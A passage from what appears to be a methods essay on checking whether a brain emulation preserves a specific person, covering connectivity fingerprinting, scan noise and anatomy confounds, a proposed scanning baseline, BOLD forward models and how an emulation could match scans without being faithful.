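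A scanner may no longer exist in ten years. If the hospital replaces it, the best remedy is to scan the person and some other volunteers on both machines within a short time, to measure how much the change of machine alone alters a profile. Researchers should also record the scanner's settings and noise level, which anyone simulating its output would need.

### Months, years and growing up

The time between baseline and emulation could be long. Horien and colleagues could still identify people above chance after three years, but that is possible even with a lot of drift. Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults is similar*, measured the drift more directly. They scanned 140 people aged 12 to 30 for eight minutes before and eight minutes after a 40-minute reward-learning task, and repeated the visit about a year and a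 half later. For every pair of scans, they tested whether the correlation alone was enough to show that both came from the same person.

The score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of scans from one person correlates more strongly than a randomly chosen pair from two people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC was 0.97 for scans taken on the same day and 0.91 for scans taken a year and a half apart, a statistically significant fall. At 0.91, a pair from two people correlates more strongly than a pair from one person about one time in eleven. The AUC did not differ significantly between participants below the median age of 20.4 years (0.93) and those above it (0.96).

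Children are a harder case, because their brains change faster. Xu and colleagues used repeated scans of 1,325 American children, aged 9 or 10 at the first visit, who returned two and four years later. Instead of comparing connectivity profiles, they trained a neural network to turn five minutes of signals from 219 regions into a short list of numbers, in such a way that lists from the same child would lie close together. In each step of training the network received a scan a, another scan p from the same child, and a scan n from a different child. The training reduced the quantity

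L = max{d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0},

where d is the distance between two lists. This loss is zero once the other child's scan is further away than the same child's by at least the margin, which the researchers set at 0.7 after trying several values. When they tested the network on children it had not seen in training, it identified 97.6 per cent from two runs in a single session at the last visit, 91 to 93 per cent across two years, and 86.6 per cent across four.

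Many of the children had siblings in the study, and scans from the same site might share features of its scanner. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all the children from each site, including siblings, in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy over the four-year interval was 86.1 per cent, so neither siblings nor sites explain the result. Without further training, the network also identified all 893 adults from 14-minute runs. With runs of four and a half minutes, it identified between 86 and 92 per cent of them, depending on which interval it had been trained on.

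Infants change even faster. *The developing brain structural and functional connectome fingerprint* followed premature babies scanned twice around the time of birth. Only 10 per cent had a functional profile that resembled their own earlier profile more than anyone else's, compared with 62 per cent for maps of the physical wiring. Yuan and colleagues reached much higher accuracy by measuring how abruptly the pattern of connectivity changes between neighbouring points on the cortex, instead of the strength of edges. This gives a map of gradients, with ridges at the borders between functional areas. To identify a child, they found the earlier scan whose map was most similar around each point, then chose the scan that matched at the most points.

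The children were between about two weeks and two and a half years old. Over average gaps of 147, 191 and 298 days, the method identified 100, 99 and 98 per cent of them, while ordinary profiles from the same scans identified at most 76 per cent in any comparison. A single whole-brain correlation between gradient maps also identified 97 to 99 per cent, so the voting was not the main reason for the difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the positions of the boundaries settle early while connection strengths keep developing. They also tested 21 children aged three to six who had been scanned asleep and awake on the same day. They identified all of them from the gradients, but at most 67 per cent from ordinary profiles.

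These results are impressive, but they are also a reason to be wary of using the same methods to check an emulation. A child gains speech and many other abilities between the first and second birthdays, yet the gradient map barely changes. The network that Xu and colleagues trained learned to ignore whatever changes within a child over the years. Both methods are good at recognising a person because they are insensitive to changes in that person, but someone checking an emulation wants to detect those changes. It would be reasonable to use these methods to confirm whose brain was copied, and to use ordinary edges, which are less stable but more sensitive, to look for changes since.

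Inheritance explains some of the stable features of a person's functional connectivity. In *Functional connectivity fingerprints at rest are similar*, a classifier trained on one twin predicted the other less well the less genetically similar the two were. An emulation that matched its original no better than a sibling does would therefore have preserved little beyond what siblings share.

### What faster recordings would add

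fMRI follows blood, so it misses anything that happens in less than a few seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that active neurons produce outside the head, and electroencephalography (EEG) records their voltages on the scalp. Both follow activity from one millisecond to the next, although neither can locate its source as precisely as fMRI, especially deep in the brain.

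EEG and MEG would be useful here for catching errors of timing. As Mineault pointed out about the fly, a wiring diagram does not show how long signals take to travel. An emulation with the wrong delays could produce the wrong fast rhythms, at ten or forty cycles a second, even if the slow blood signals in its regions were correctly correlated. This is an inference, but there is evidence that the fast recordings are individual enough to serve as a baseline. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Specificity and Permanence of Electroencephalography Functional Connectivity*, recorded people six times over six months and identified them with over 90 per cent accuracy. MEG measurements become less stable more noticeably over time. *MEG-Derived Symptom-Sensitive Biomarkers with Long-Term Test-Retest Reliability* gives an average correlation across 103 brain regions of 0.85 after an hour, in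 613 people, and 0.67 after an average of 16 months, in 253. A MEG baseline more than a year old would therefore need repeating.

### Identifying people from pure noise

A scan contains traces of the head's shape and movement as well as the activity of neurons, and these traces also differ between people and persist for years. An emulation might match the original person's profile because it reproduces them, even if its simulated neurons behave quite differently. It might also fail to match because it has no heartbeat to affect the signal.

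*Spurious correlations in surface-based functional brain imaging* (Jeganathan, Koussis and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. Many researchers transfer fMRI data from the scanner's cubes onto a model of the person's folded cortex, a mesh of triangles whose corners are called vertices. Jeganathan and colleagues took the cortical meshes of 20 people and replaced the brain activity with an independent random signal of 500 time points at each vertex. They then smoothed the signals along the surface with a narrow, two-millimetre filter, as is usual in processing such data. They did this twice for each person to produce a first and a second "scan".

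The two scans contained no brain activity and shared only the shape of the cortex. When the researchers compared connectivity between the vertices inside one region at a time, they still matched second scans to first scans correctly 98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent by guessing. Accuracy in the worst of the 300 regions was 75 per cent.

The cause is the uneven spacing of the mesh. Vertices lie about one millimetre apart in the grooves of the cortex and about three millimetres apart on the crests. Smoothing mixes the signals of close neighbours, so it correlates vertices in the grooves much more than those on the crests. The resulting pattern of correlations follows the folds, which differ from person to person. Transferring the data onto a fine mesh has the same effect before any smoothing, because one cube of the original image can supply several vertices in a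 groove.

Connectivity between whole regions did not have this problem. After averaging the noise within each of the 300 regions, Jeganathan and colleagues identified people at the chance rate of 5 per cent. Most of the studies described so far, including those by Finn and colleagues and by Byrge and Kennedy, used regional averages, so this noise does not explain their success. Leaving out pairs of vertices less than five millimetres apart also reduced identification from noise to chance, while identification from real scans still worked well beyond that distance.

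However, Jeganathan and colleagues warn that regional homogeneity, the local measure that worked well for Larabi and colleagues, will be artificially high in the grooves when calculated on a surface mesh, because it compares neighbouring points. Larabi and colleagues used small spheres in the original volume, where the noise study found no such bias, so it is less likely to have affected their result. Yuan and colleagues calculated their gradient maps on a mesh from differences between neighbouring vertices, so the folds could contribute to the maps' accuracy. A gradient of whole connectivity patterns differs from a correlation between neighbours, though, and running the method on noise would test whether the folds contribute.

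Separating brain activity from anatomy matters more for an emulation than for a living volunteer. Builders would presumably start from a detailed scan of the person's brain tissue, so they would know the exact shape of its folds. If they projected the emulation's activity onto that same cortex, a vertex-level comparison could identify the right person even if the emulation produced only noise.

### Movement, heartbeat and breathing

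Moving the head by a fraction of a millimetre shifts tissue from one measured cube to the next and changes many signals at once, which creates false correlations. Each heartbeat makes the vessels and the surrounding fluid pulse. Breathing alters the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which changes blood flow throughout the brain. People differ in how they fidget and breathe, and their habits persist, so these effects could also identify them.

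Xifra-Porxas and colleagues (2021) used data from the Human Connectome Project to test whether body signals explain why scans can identify people. Movement, heart rate and breathing each produced false connectivity in particular networks, and people could be identified from these patterns more often than chance. But identification improved when the researchers removed the effects of these processes from the scans, which would be hard to explain if the body were the main source of individuality. Gratton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about movement, because adding the average movement in each condition to their model did not change how much of the variance it explained.

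Broader physical traits also explain a small part of the differences between people's profiles. In the preprint *Cognitive-Behavioral Predictors of Individual Variability of Functional Connectivity in Healthy Young Adults*, Hawco, Gallucci and colleagues (2026) measured how unusual each person's profile was for 1,012 people. Demographic characteristics, sleep, sex and brain volume together explained 9.22 per cent of the differences. Some of this may well be neural, as sleep affects neurons as well as blood.

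### Where the regions lie

A standard parcellation puts region 17 in the same place in everyone, but the functional area it is meant to cover may lie a few millimetres further back in one person or be half as large in another. The average signal for region 17 then includes a strip of its neighbour, which changes every edge involving region 17 even if the connections themselves are the same. *Three types of individual variation in brain networks* (Gordon and Nelson, 2021) distinguishes these differences in the position and size of areas from differences in the strength of their connections and differences in how the networks are arranged.

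Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2018) found that the shape and exact position of brain regions strongly affect estimates of connectivity, and concluded that researchers often mistake differences in this layout for differences in connection strength. Gratton and colleagues found that layout mattered less. When they drew the regions separately for each person, the individual effects shrank only slightly. The two groups used different methods, and it is not settled how much of an ordinary connectivity profile reflects layout.

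The layout of brain regions is part of the brain, so unlike a heartbeat it is not contamination. However, builders could copy it from the tissue without getting the activity right. Drawing the regions to fit the person would help to separate the two, but it can also bring some anatomy back in. Jeganathan and colleagues found that in a commonly used set of personalised parcellations, each person's boundaries follow their own folds more closely than another person's. The safest course is to run the comparison with both a standard and a personalised parcellation and to trust only findings that appear in both.

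### Cleaning the signal, and what it costs

The most common way to remove unwanted signals is regression, in which researchers fit curves that track a nuisance, such as the recorded head position, to each brain signal and subtract the best fit. In *Spine-prints* (2026), Ricchi, Santoro and colleagues looked for connectivity fingerprints in the spinal cord, where bodily noise is worse than in the brain. They recorded participants' pulse and breathing and derived 32 nuisance curves from them. Subtracting a fitted curve always removes some of a signal, even when the two are unrelated. One of their datasets had 250 time points per run, so 32 arbitrary curves would remove about 13 per cent of the variance of pure noise. With the same number of curves, the percentage is smaller in longer recordings.

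Deleting the moments when the head moved, known as scrubbing, removes the worst distortions, but Xu and colleagues avoided it because it shortens each person's recording by a different amount. Another option is to exclude people, as Jalbrzikowski and colleagues did with five participants whose heads moved by more than half a millimetre on average between successive images. The person to be emulated can't be excluded, so if that person moves too much, the only remedy is to schedule extra sessions.

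The most contested step is subtracting the average signal of the whole brain. This removes much of the effect of breathing, but also any real activity that the whole brain shares, such as changes in alertness, and it pushes some correlations below zero. In a comparison with an emulation, which need not simulate breathing, it could remove some of the original person's brain activity but leave the corresponding activity in the emulation.

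Choosing among these steps by their effect on reliability can mislead. A person's way of fidgeting is reliable, so a pipeline that leaves it in may score better than one that removes it. Noble and colleagues warn against "promoting reliability at the expense of validity". *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* proposes comparing processing methods by how well they identify people, since the ICC has its own limits as a measure. But identification also benefits from anything specific to the person, including the folds of the cortex. For an emulation, it would be better to choose steps known to remove specific bodily effects and to accept some loss of accuracy.

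### A baseline design

The amounts of data in the following design come from the Midnight Scan Club. The rest follows from the evidence above, but nobody has tested it for this purpose.

| Choice | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Session | About 65 minutes: 30 at rest with eyes open, 35 on four tasks | Exceeds the 25 minutes that reliable individual differences require, and records the person's response to tasks |
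| First block | Ten sessions over five weeks, at the same hour, with the same rule about food and coffee | Raises an edge with an ICC of 0.36 to about 0.85 and samples ordinary variation between days |
| Later blocks | Four sessions every year | Separates slow drift from daily variation and keeps the baseline recent |
| Scanner | One machine with fixed settings, each resting scan split between the two phase-encoding directions | Limits differences due to the machine and offsets distortion |
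| Body | Continuous pulse, breathing and head position, and a camera on the eyes | Allows cleaning and shows when the person dozed off |
| Anatomy | A detailed structural scan in every block | Provides the cortical surface and the personalised parcellation |
| Fast activity | MEG at rest and during the same tasks, twice in the first block and once a year | Covers errors of timing that fMRI misses |
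| Comparison group | At least 100 people of similar age on the same scanner, with siblings where possible | Shows how close a stranger or a relative comes |

The first block takes about 11 hours in the scanner, and each later year takes about four and a half. Ten sessions are enough to estimate a person's usual range but not its extremes. How far outside that range a profile must fall to count as changed is a separate decision. If the person falls ill or starts a new drug, the sessions before and after should stay in separate sets, because illness and drugs can both alter connectivity.

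A larger comparison group would be a harder test. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary profiles would identify 62 per cent of people in a group of 10,000 and 42 per cent in a group of 100,000. Scanning that many strangers would be expensive, but including siblings in a smaller group partly makes up for its size.

A custodian other than the builders should keep the recordings. fMRI is too coarse to guide construction, so the builders may not need any of these scans, and the entire baseline can be held out for testing. If they do need some to adjust the emulation, the custodian could give them the first five sessions and the first year's repeat and keep the rest.

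The researchers should write down their choice of parcellations, cleaning steps and similarity measure before they see any output from the emulation. They should also run the complete procedure on random noise placed on the person's own cortex, as Jeganathan and colleagues recommend for studies of this kind. If the noise matches the person more often than expected by chance, the procedure is detecting anatomy, and they need to change it while the person is still available for new scans.

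## Getting a comparable signal from an emulation

The baseline consists mostly of BOLD scans, which track blood oxygen. An emulation would produce simulated neural activity and have no blood, so researchers would need a forward model to convert its output before comparing it with the baseline. A forward model calculates the signal a scanner would have recorded from that activity. Researchers who simulate whole brains already use forward models, and an emulation would need the same steps on a far larger scale.

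### From simulated neurons to a simulated scan

The researchers first choose which neural quantity drives the blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal. An emulation would offer several, such as the number of spikes each neuron fires or the total current arriving at its synapses, and these differ when a region receives a lot of input but sends little output. Domhof (2022), a doctoral thesis on whole-brain models, used the activity of each region's excitatory neurons. In that model, neural activity fluctuated about ten times a second, while BOLD signals take more than ten seconds to complete a cycle, so comparing the two directly would have been meaningless.

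The usual next step is the Balloon–Windkessel model, which treats the small veins in each piece of tissue as a balloon that swells when more blood flows in. It tracks a signal s that widens the vessels, the inflow of blood f, the volume of blood in the veins v, and the amount of oxygen-poor haemoglobin in them q. At rest s is 0 and the others are 1. Neural activity z drives them as follows, in the form Karl Friston and colleagues published in 2003.

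| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| ds/dt = z − κs − γ(f − 1) | Neural activity raises the signal, which fades by itself and falls faster when inflow is already high |
| df/dt = s | Inflow grows for as long as the signal is positive |
| τ · dv/dt = f − v^(1/α) | The veins swell when more blood enters than leaves |
| τ · dq/dt = f · E(f)/ρ − v^(1/α) · q/v | Oxygen-poor haemoglobin builds up as tissue takes oxygen from the inflow, and drains away with the outflow |
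| y = V₀[7ρ(1 − q) + 2(1 − q/v) + (2ρ − 0.2)(1 − v)] | The BOLD signal y rises as oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls, with a small correction for the swelling |

Here E(f) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f) is the share of oxygen the tissue extracts, which equals ρ at rest and falls as blood flow increases. Common values are κ = 0.65 and γ = 0.41 per second, τ = 0.98 seconds, α = 0.32, ρ = 0.34 and V₀ = 0.02.

If neural activity rises to z = 0.2, in arbitrary units, and stays there until the system settles, the rates of change are zero and f = 1 + 0.2/0.41 = 1.49, so blood inflow is up by 49 per cent. The tissue now extracts 24 per cent of the oxygen instead of 34. The veins swell by 14 per cent but hold 19 per cent less oxygen-poor haemoglobin, and the scanner signal rises by about 2 per cent (y = 0.019).

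The researchers would run these equations for every small cube of simulated tissue, record y every second or two as a scanner does, and average it across the cubes in each region of the parcellation. Then they would add noise, because real scans are noisy.

The score a perfect emulation should get depends on how noisy the scans are. If two scans of one person combine the same stable profile with independent noise and correlate at r, the stable profile alone would correlate with either scan at √r. *Toward Personalized Neuroscience* (Barkhau, Pellengahr and colleagues, 2025) compared eight-minute scans that 491 healthy people had two years apart. A person's two profiles shared 31 per cent of their variance on average, a correlation of about 0.56. Counting any real change over the two years as noise, a perfect emulation of one of these people should correlate with a single scan at about 0.56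 if its simulated scan were equally noisy, and at √0.56 = 0.75 if it had no noise. If a noise-free simulated scan scored 0.60, an examiner who ignored this difference might think the emulation had done better than a second scan of the person, when it had fallen well short of 0.75.

Researchers should estimate scanner noise region by region from the baseline, because it is stronger in some regions than in others. Noise that weakened every edge by the same proportion would not change the correlation between two profiles. The simulated recording should be as long as the real ones. Researchers would then clean it in the same way and correlate every pair of regions to obtain the emulation's connectivity profile.

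### When only the blood is wrong

An emulation could reproduce the person's neural activity perfectly and still produce the wrong profile, because blood vessels do not respond equally fast everywhere. Take two regions, A and B, whose neural activity is identical, and suppose that the blood in B responds d seconds later than the blood in A. A rhythm that repeats w times per second then contributes cos(2πwd) to their correlation instead of 1. Barkhau and colleagues, like many others, keep only rhythms between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second. If all of these were equally strong, the edge between A and B would be

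r(d) = [sin(0.2πd) − sin(0.02πd)] / (0.18πd),

which is 0.93 for a delay of one second, 0.73 for two seconds and 0.45 for three. Resting signals are strongest at the slow end of the range, so the true loss would be smaller.

If the forward model used the same blood-flow settings for every region, the emulation's edge between A and B would be 1, while the person's scans would give 0.73. Other edges involving B would be off too, and an examiner might conclude that the builders had wired region B incorrectly. Current models routinely make this simplification. Barkhau and colleagues, for instance, adjusted up to 23,875 neural settings for each scan but kept all the blood-flow settings fixed.

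Adjusting the blood-flow settings until the emulation matches would be worse, since it could hide a real wiring error. Blood-flow errors and wiring errors are hard to tell apart from BOLD signals alone. In *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) found that their models fitted brain scans much better when activity in one region could suppress activity in another. They point out that this apparent suppression need not come from inhibitory neurons and could also reflect signal delays or the balance between blood volume and blood flow.

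Researchers would do better to measure the person's own vessels while they still can. During a task, they know when each picture or sound occurred, so they can measure how long each region that reacts to it takes to respond, although this delay includes the time the neurons take. Holding one's breath widens vessels throughout the brain, which gives another estimate of how quickly and strongly each region's vessels respond. Researchers could then fix the settings before seeing the emulation's output, also run that output through several hundred other plausible settings, and attribute a mismatch to the neurons only if it persisted under nearly all of the settings.

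Researchers can instead remove the estimated blood response from the real scans, a step called deconvolution. The models in *Task-induced topological and geometrical changes in whole-brain dynamics predict cognitive individual differences* use deconvolved signals. Deconvolution relies on the same knowledge of the person's vessels, so a wrong delay would distort the comparison just as much.

### What rest means without a body

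A volunteer at rest in a scanner still receives a lot of input. The machine is loud, the bed presses against the back, the heart beats, and the volunteer may be hungry or half asleep. A human emulation without a body would receive none of this unless its builders supplied it. Without any input, it would be closer to a person under sensory deprivation than to a volunteer resting in a scanner, so even a perfect copy of the brain might produce a different connectivity profile from the original's.

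Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers do not yet consistently connect brain models to simulated bodies and surroundings. In most current models, rest is a choice of input settings. Barkhau and colleagues, for example, set outside stimulation to zero and drove each region with a steady background input and random noise. The Digital Twin Brain, a simulation project at Fudan University in Shanghai, instead derives the input from the scan. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) estimated the currents flowing into each of 378 brain areas by fitting the simulated BOLD signal to a real one. Neither method suits an emulation, because background noise is a poor substitute for input from a body, and fitting the input to the scan would use up the data needed for the test.

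Builders could simulate the whole scanning session, with a body lying still, the noise of the machine and a cross to look at. Any detail they got wrong could cause a mismatch. They would also have no control over what the emulation thought about, and an emulation that had just learned it was an emulation might not let its mind wander in the usual way.

A film would remove much of this uncertainty because the person and the emulation would get the same pictures and sounds at the same moments. It would also allow a stricter test, in which researchers correlate each region's signal in the person with the same region's signal in the emulation, second by second. With two resting recordings, they can compare only summaries such as connectivity profiles, because the activity isn't aligned in time. If the person had watched the film twice, the agreement between the two viewings would show how much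 agreement to expect from the emulation.

Films drive everyone's brain activity in similar ways, so strangers' scans would also match to some extent, and the comparison group would have to watch the same film. The emulation might look at a different part of the picture than the person did, so researchers would need the person's recorded eye movements to judge whether the two had seen the same thing. If the builders preserved the brain after the baseline scans, a faithful emulation would also remember the film from those scans, and its first viewing would correspond to the person's next viewing.

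Tasks also have the advantage of fixed timing, and those that only require watching or listening would suit an emulation best. If the person pressed buttons in the scanner, the emulation would need at least a simulated hand that could move and feel. Zanichelli and colleagues want brain models to be tested on their responses to controlled disturbances as well as on predicting activity, and a film or a task is a mild disturbance of this kind.

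Resting scans would still be worth comparing. If an emulation matched the person during films and tasks but not at rest, the missing body and surroundings would be the first explanation to check.

### How well personalised models match people now

A personalised whole-brain model is a simplified simulation of interacting brain regions, each represented by a few equations, with settings adjusted to one person's scans. The links between regions usually come from diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by the movement of water along them. A computer then searches for the settings that make the simulated connectivity profile correlate most highly with the measured one. These models are the only attempts to match a simulated profile to a particular person.

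Domhof, Eickhoff and Popovych (2022), in *Reliability and subject specificity of personalized whole-brain dynamical models*, built personalized models for 200 healthy people with four scans each, using eight parcellations and six versions of the model. Most versions had two settings, the strength of the long-range links and the delay of signals along them, and the researchers tried 3,072 combinations for each person. They then compared each simulated profile with the person's other scans, which they had not used to fit it. In every condition, the simulated profiles resembled these scans more than strangers' scans, but the difference was too small to identify people well.

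The same simulated profiles could identify people well when compared with one another. Domhof and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's four scans. In the most personalised versions, which used the person's own wiring and the rhythm of each of their brain regions, the four simulated profiles were so alike that they sometimes identified people better than real scans did. A person's models can therefore resemble one another, and differ from other people's, without closely matching that person's scans. The accuracy of "up to 70%" in the study's abstract comes from matching simulated profiles to anatomical wiring rather than to scans of activity, so it shows that the models retain some of the wiring they were built from.

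In almost every comparison across parcellations, the models that fitted the scans better were less specific to the individual, probably because a model improves its fit most by reproducing what all brains have in common.

Barkhau and colleagues examined how much the number of settings matters, using 1,444 scans from 953 healthy people and a parcellation with 219 regions. Their smallest model had four settings for the whole brain. Another let three of the four vary by region, for a total of 658 settings. The largest let the strength of every link vary, for a total of 23,875. They measured how much of the variance in a person's measured profile the simulated profile explained, and how often the right scan was its closest match among all 1,444.

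| Compared with a person's measured profile | Variance explained | Approximate correlation | Right scan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 4 settings | 4% | 0.20 | 0.14% |
| Model with 658 settings | 19% | 0.44 | 25.9% |
| Model with 23,875 settings | 57% | 0.75 | 99.8% |
| The person's anatomical wiring | 4% | 0.20 | 0.07% |
| Average profile of all participants | 37% | 0.61 | None, as it is the same for everyone |
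| The person's own scan two years away | 31% | 0.56 | Not reported |

Random guessing would pick the right scan 0.07 per cent of the time, so the smallest model did hardly better than chance. The average profile of all participants resembled a person's scan more than that person's other scan did, because averaging 1,444 scans cancels almost all the noise and leaves the layout common to human brains. A correlation of 0.61 can therefore be reached without any information about the individual. Anyone comparing an emulation with the original should first subtract the group average from both profiles, so that only what is specific to the individual contributes to the score.

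The largest model is harder to interpret. It correlated with the scans at about 0.75, the score worked out above for a perfect, noise-free copy of the person. But 219 regions give only 23,871 edges, so the model had four more settings than the profile had edges. It could have reached the same score by reproducing much of the scan, including its noise. A second scan of the same person would help to decide between these explanations. A perfect copy should also correlate with that scan at 0.75, while a model that had copied the first scan and its noise should reach only about 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42. Barkhau and colleagues scored each model on the scan they had fitted it to, so their near-perfect identification does not show which explanation is right.

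The same caution applies to the most successful recent models. Luppi and colleagues started from the anatomical wiring of each of 100 people and adjusted the strength of every existing link separately. When links could only be positive, the simulated and measured profiles correlated at 0.51. When links could also be negative, about a quarter became negative and the correlation rose to 0.74. The models also became more individual, with differential identifiability between models and scans rising from 0.16 to 0.31. These figures describe the scans used for fitting. The models also came to resemble other people's scans more closely, which Luppi and colleagues take as a sign that they had captured something about brains in general rather than noise.

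Results for patients are weaker. In *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease*, models of 30 people with the disease correlated with the measured profiles at 0.45 on average. Two recordings of the same person in Gratton's study correlated at 0.79 to 0.87, but each profile drew on hours of scanning. The study by Barkhau and colleagues gives a fairer comparison because its models and repeat scans use the same cohort, scanners and parcellation.

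The Fudan project reports the highest correlations, but its researchers kept correcting the simulation towards the real signal as each new reading arrived, using a technique from weather forecasting called data assimilation. The correlations therefore show how closely the simulation could track a recording, not whether it would have produced that signal by itself. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the correlation between the simulated and real BOLD signals at rest averaged 0.93 across all the small cubes (voxels) of the brain, after the researchers shifted the simulated signal by two scanner readings to remove a lag.

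*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) extended the method to a task in which a person rated pictures. The researchers fed previously fitted input currents into the regions that handle perception, and the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.75 on average across the cortex. They also predicted the person's ratings from simulated activity outside the input regions. This is closer to what a film test would require, although the input still came from the person's scan rather than from the pictures. The 2024 version of the model had 9.45 million spiking neurons, about one for every 9,000 in a human brain.

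Even a test on separate data can be too easy to pass. *Task-induced topological and geometrical changes in whole-brain dynamics predict cognitive individual differences* fitted models to scans from one visit and used them to predict the next reading in scans from another. At rest, the full model explained 63.5 per cent of the variance, and a model with no interaction between regions explained 63.2 per cent. BOLD signals change slowly, so a model can predict the next reading well from the last one without any connectivity. A high score on this test would therefore be almost no evidence that an emulation's regions work together as the person's did.

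An emulation would depend most on information about the brain's wiring, but a person's own wiring has not clearly improved simulations of their brain activity. In *Comparing individual and group-level simulated neurophysiological brain connectivity*, Kulik, Douw and colleagues (2023) simulated MEG recordings and found that models built on other people's wiring fitted a person about as well as models built on the person's own. This may reflect poor wiring data rather than anything about brains, because diffusion MRI gives only a blurred picture of large fibre bundles. An emulation based on a map of individual synapses would start from much better data, so the weak results of today's models don't predict how well emulations would do.

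### Recording closer to the neurons

Many of these difficulties arise because fMRI measures neural activity indirectly, through blood flow. MEG and EEG also cover most of the brain but don't depend on blood flow. They still need a forward model to calculate the fields that the brain's electric currents produce outside the head, but its physics is better understood and it depends mainly on the shape and conductivity of the head. Singh, Braver and colleagues fit models with hundreds of neural populations directly to one person's MEG or EEG in *Precision data-driven modeling of cortical dynamics reveals person-specific mechanisms underpinning brain electrophysiology*. *Identification of modulated whole-brain dynamical models from nonstationary electrophysiological data* split each person's EEG in half and fitted a model to each half. Link strengths correlated at 0.77 between models of the same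 person and at 0.62 between models of different people. The difference is modest, and both halves were recorded at the same level of sedation.

Electrodes inside the brain record closest to the neurons, and comparing their recordings with an emulation would be simple in principle. The builders could find the electrode tracks in the preserved tissue, place virtual electrodes at the same points in the emulation, and calculate the voltages there. Because neural activity is chaotic, they would compare firing rates and responses to pictures or sounds rather than exact spike times. This comparison could reveal errors that disappear in a regional average, such as a group of neurons that fires at the right overall rate but responds to the wrong things.

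The main drawback is that implanted electrodes cover little of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best probes now record several thousand neurons at once. Five thousand is about one in 17 million of the neurons in a human brain. Larger electrodes that average over many neurons reach more places, but researchers can compute an edge only if both of its regions have electrodes. With electrodes in 40 of 268 regions, they could compute 780 of the 35,778 edges, or 2 per cent. Surgeons also implant electrodes mainly to locate the source of epileptic seizures, so they put them where the brain may be abnormal. Opening a healthy person's skull only to improve a baseline would be hard to justify.

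If someone already has electrodes for medical reasons, the recordings would be well worth keeping. They would be more widely useful for testing the forward model, which doesn't require an emulation. Patients could watch a film while the electrodes record, then watch it again in an fMRI scanner if their implants allow it. Researchers could run the recorded neural activity through the blood-flow equations and compare the result with the BOLD signal from the same locations. From the error, they could estimate how much of a mismatch between a person and an emulation the forward model could cause by itself.

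## How an emulation could match the scans without preserving the person

A wrong blood-flow setting can make a faithful emulation fail the comparison with the original person's scans. An unfaithful emulation can also pass, which is more dangerous because people would then trust it.

A computer can produce a signal with anyone's connectivity profile without simulating a brain. Suppose that regions A and B correlate at 0.6 in the person's scans. Draw two independent streams of random numbers, e₁ and e₂, each with a variance of 1, and set

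A = e₁, B = 0.6 · e₁ + 0.8 · e₂.

B also has a variance of 1 (0.36 + 0.64), and over a long recording the two signals correlate at 0.6. The same method works for 268 regions and reproduces every edge at once.

An emulation could match the scans for reasons that have little to do with preserving the person. The builder might have tuned it to the test scans, a different circuit might produce similar activity, or the builder might have designed it to pass the check because they benefit from a pass.

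### Tuning the emulation to the test scans

The builder would have to estimate the settings that a wiring diagram leaves out, and the person's scans are an obvious source. If the emulation is later tested against the same scans, part of the match will come from the fitting. Barkhau and colleagues' largest model had this weakness.

Data leakage is the general name for this problem, in which information from the test reaches the model beforehand. In *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2023) studied it in models that make predictions about people from their connectivity, and called it an incorrect practice in every case. Their result is the title of the journal version, *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024).

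Leakage can happen even if the builder never fits anything to the test scan. Suppose the builder tries 50 versions of the emulation and keeps the one that scores best on that scan. If all 50 are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score will still be about 0.07 above the average. In Gratton and colleagues' data, a change in what a person was doing lowered the similarity between that person's profiles by only slightly more.

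Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to electrode recordings from monkeys in five experiments. During this process, they checked whether a decoder could read the same information from the artificial data as from the real neurons. In one experiment, this information was whether the monkey had been cued to attend to colour or to movement. Under two common similarity measures, the artificial data for that experiment scored close to the maximum of 1, yet the decoder read the cue from them less accurately than from the monkey's neurons.

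One of the two measures, centred kernel alignment, depends mainly on the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, but weaker patterns can carry information about the task. Cloos and colleagues also found that no single score indicates a good match in every experiment. Under another measure, a score above 0.5 was enough for the artificial data to carry most of the task information in one experiment, but another experiment required a score above 0.8.

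These measures compare responses to stimuli, so applying the result to connectivity profiles is an inference. But a builder who only maximised the correlation would probably capture the layout common to all brains first, as the personalised models did.

### Different circuits with similar activity

Someone who built an emulation without ever seeing the scans could still get the circuit wrong. The classic demonstration comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Some of its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups fire bursts in a fixed order.

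Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths each and the other three had six, ranging from no effect to nearly complete control of the receiving neuron. They chose the neurons from pools of five, five and six versions with different electrical properties. That makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synapses and 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 sets of neurons, or 20,250,000 circuits. They simulated every one and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

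| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 timing features also lie within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features also lie within 10% of one chosen circuit's | 633 | 0.003% |

The 452,516 circuits in the third row included all 150 sets of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, and the other had to be weak. The non-zero strengths spanned two orders of magnitude. Even among the 633 circuits in the last row, which had almost the same rhythm, most synapses covered the full range.

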